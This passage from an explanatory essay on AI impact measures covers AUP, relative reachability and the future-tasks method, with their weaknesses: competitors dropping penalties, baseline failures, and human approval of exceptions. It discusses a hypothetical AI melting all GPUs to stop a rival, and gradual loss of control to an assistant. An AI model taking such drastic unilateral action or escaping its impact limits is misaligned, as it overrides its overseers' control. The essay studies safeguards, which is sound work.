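A designer could fix the problem in the newspaper example by measuring impact against a world where neither agent acts. That would require the operators to know about each other and agree on how to share the penalty. Osogami's joint count of actions has the same difficulty with agents that collaborate by chance, and the agents in the newspaper example don't need to collaborate at all.

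### Competitors who drop the penalty

All of this assumes that developers use the measure. Turner's 2019 collection of reasons for pessimism included the extra computing, engineers' time and longer training that this would require. Tuning λ cautiously adds to these demands. Competition gives developers a reason to skip the measure or tune it less carefully.

Another reason he gave concerns a world where people know how to build powerful AI but not how to align it, which is probably where impact measures would matter most. Every developer in that world has to keep the penalty strong enough, because the first one to weaken it too far or abandon it "ends the game". For illustration, if 20 developers each had an independent 2% chance per year of doing this, the chance that at least one would do it is about 33% in the first year and 87% within five years.

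Demski thought the design was risky because it gives people a slider between safety and capability and relies on them to keep it near the safe end. He preferred a method where moving away from the safe setting makes the system obviously worse at what its users want. Barnett expected specialised AI services to outcompete a general agent held back by a penalty.

Any safeguard with drawbacks faces this problem, and governments can require safeguards that companies wouldn't choose. But a legal minimum for λ would mean little, because the same value can be strict or lax depending on the units of the reward. Regulators would instead have to agree on how to measure impact and set a limit on it.

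The temptation grows with the amount of performance the penalty takes away. In Overman and Bayati's text games, a 15% target barely lowered the agent's reward in one game but lowered it by about a fifth in the other, which would be a large loss for a company in a close race.

### When the safe action is a drastic one

If some developers drop the penalty, people may want a well-behaved AI to stop the resulting systems. Schimpf and Fluri argue that a side-effect method must therefore allow some high-impact actions. Their deliberately simple example is an AI that has to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, before somebody builds a dangerous rival. Relative reachability, AUP and the future-tasks method can't distinguish this from a harmful action of the same size. A designer could explicitly reward the exceptions, but would have to list them in advance.

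Schimpf and Fluri also describe a case where the future-tasks method would stop restraining the agent entirely. This would happen if a second AI wrecked the planet in the baseline, the simulated world where the agent never acted. The simulated agent could then complete no future tasks, so the bonus would fall to zero whatever the real agent did.

In the earlier vase example, the robot would get no bonus whether it spared or broke the vase, so it would have no reason to take the detour. This happens even if the real agent has prevented the disaster. Schimpf and Fluri call this a hypothesis and haven't tested it, but it follows from the formula. Relative reachability has the same flaw when it uses the same baseline, because an agent can't lose access to states that were already out of reach.

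One proposal, from the discussion under their post, is to let people approve exceptions. When its task seemed to need a high-impact action, the agent would stop, report the side effect and wait. If its supervisor agreed, the supervisor would rewrite the task to include the effect. One commenter objected that almost every decision rules something out, so an agent that reported every conflict would hand nearly all its decisions back to the supervisor. The idea looked more promising for a system that makes only a few large decisions, as long as a person can understand the plan.

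The agent could also learn to predict what its supervisor would say, and go ahead when it was confident enough. But its confidence would fall as the number of equally good plans grew. With two such plans, it can be at most 50% confident that the supervisor would pick a given one, and with twenty, at most 5%, even if the supervisor would accept any of them. Asking whether a plan is acceptable, instead of which plan is best, would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't help the supervisor judge a plan that is too complicated to follow.

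Human approval seems workable for exceptions that are rare, slow and easy to explain, but defence against another AI may be none of these. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and an attack by a capable AI could be as quick. Approval also removes the impact limit for the largest actions, so safety then depends on the supervisor's judgement.

Naiff and Goel suggest weighing impact against value, as an investor weighs risk against return. The agent would refuse actions with a high impact and a low or very uncertain value, such as restraining somebody it predicts might commit a crime. It could still take a drastic action whose benefit was large and clear, which would permit some kinds of defence. But the agent would need a trustworthy estimate of value in the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

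Schimpf and Fluri note that the conflict disappears if people don't rely on an AI for protection. They mention stopping development of such systems altogether. A low-impact AI fits best in a world where governments can enforce limits themselves, which is close to the situation Christiano thought unlikely.

### How the researchers' views have changed

Turner was fairly hopeful in his 2019 grant application, where he wrote that AUP went "a long way" towards defining impact and limiting it. In a 2020 series of posts, he gave a 70% probability to the conjecture that catastrophes come from power-seeking, and 85% to an ideal version of AUP preventing catastrophe if the conjecture is true. Multiplying these gives about a 60% chance that the conjecture is true and ideal AUP would prevent catastrophe. He gave only a 25% chance that a simple formula for preventing catastrophe exists. These estimates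 don't account for whether developers would use such a measure, and in the same series he said he was "not that excited" about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI.

In 2022, looking back on his PhD, he called AUP "pointless" for aligning artificial general intelligence, though he still thought the experimental result was remarkable. He wished he had stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking much earlier. A new theory of how people acquire their values had made him more optimistic about alignment and more pessimistic about older approaches, including AUP. The theory hadn't given him specific new objections, so his change of mind is hard to use as evidence against any particular part of the method. He suspected he had clung to the idea that AUP could work because he had no better source of hope.

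Turner later warned against treating reward as a system's goal. If he is right, subtracting an impact penalty from the reward doesn't ensure that low impact becomes one of the trained system's goals.

Naiff and Goel still called impact measures promising in 2023, at least for the medium term, while listing many unsolved problems. Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly gives them a smaller role. Nayebi makes low impact one of five ranked objectives, Overman and Bayati want their penalty combined with monitoring of individual actions, and Osogami accepts that impact measures could help but not that they are enough.

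Used this way, a measure doesn't have to catch every catastrophe, and other safeguards can cover some of what it misses. The combination helps less if the safeguards share a blind spot. For example, a monitor and an impact measure may miss the same disaster if both depend on the same model of the world. Nayebi's model tracks a gradual loss of control to one assistant, and Osogami's limits can cover groups of agents that report to each other, but neither would stop people from voluntarily handing over their decisions, one harmless-looking job at a time.
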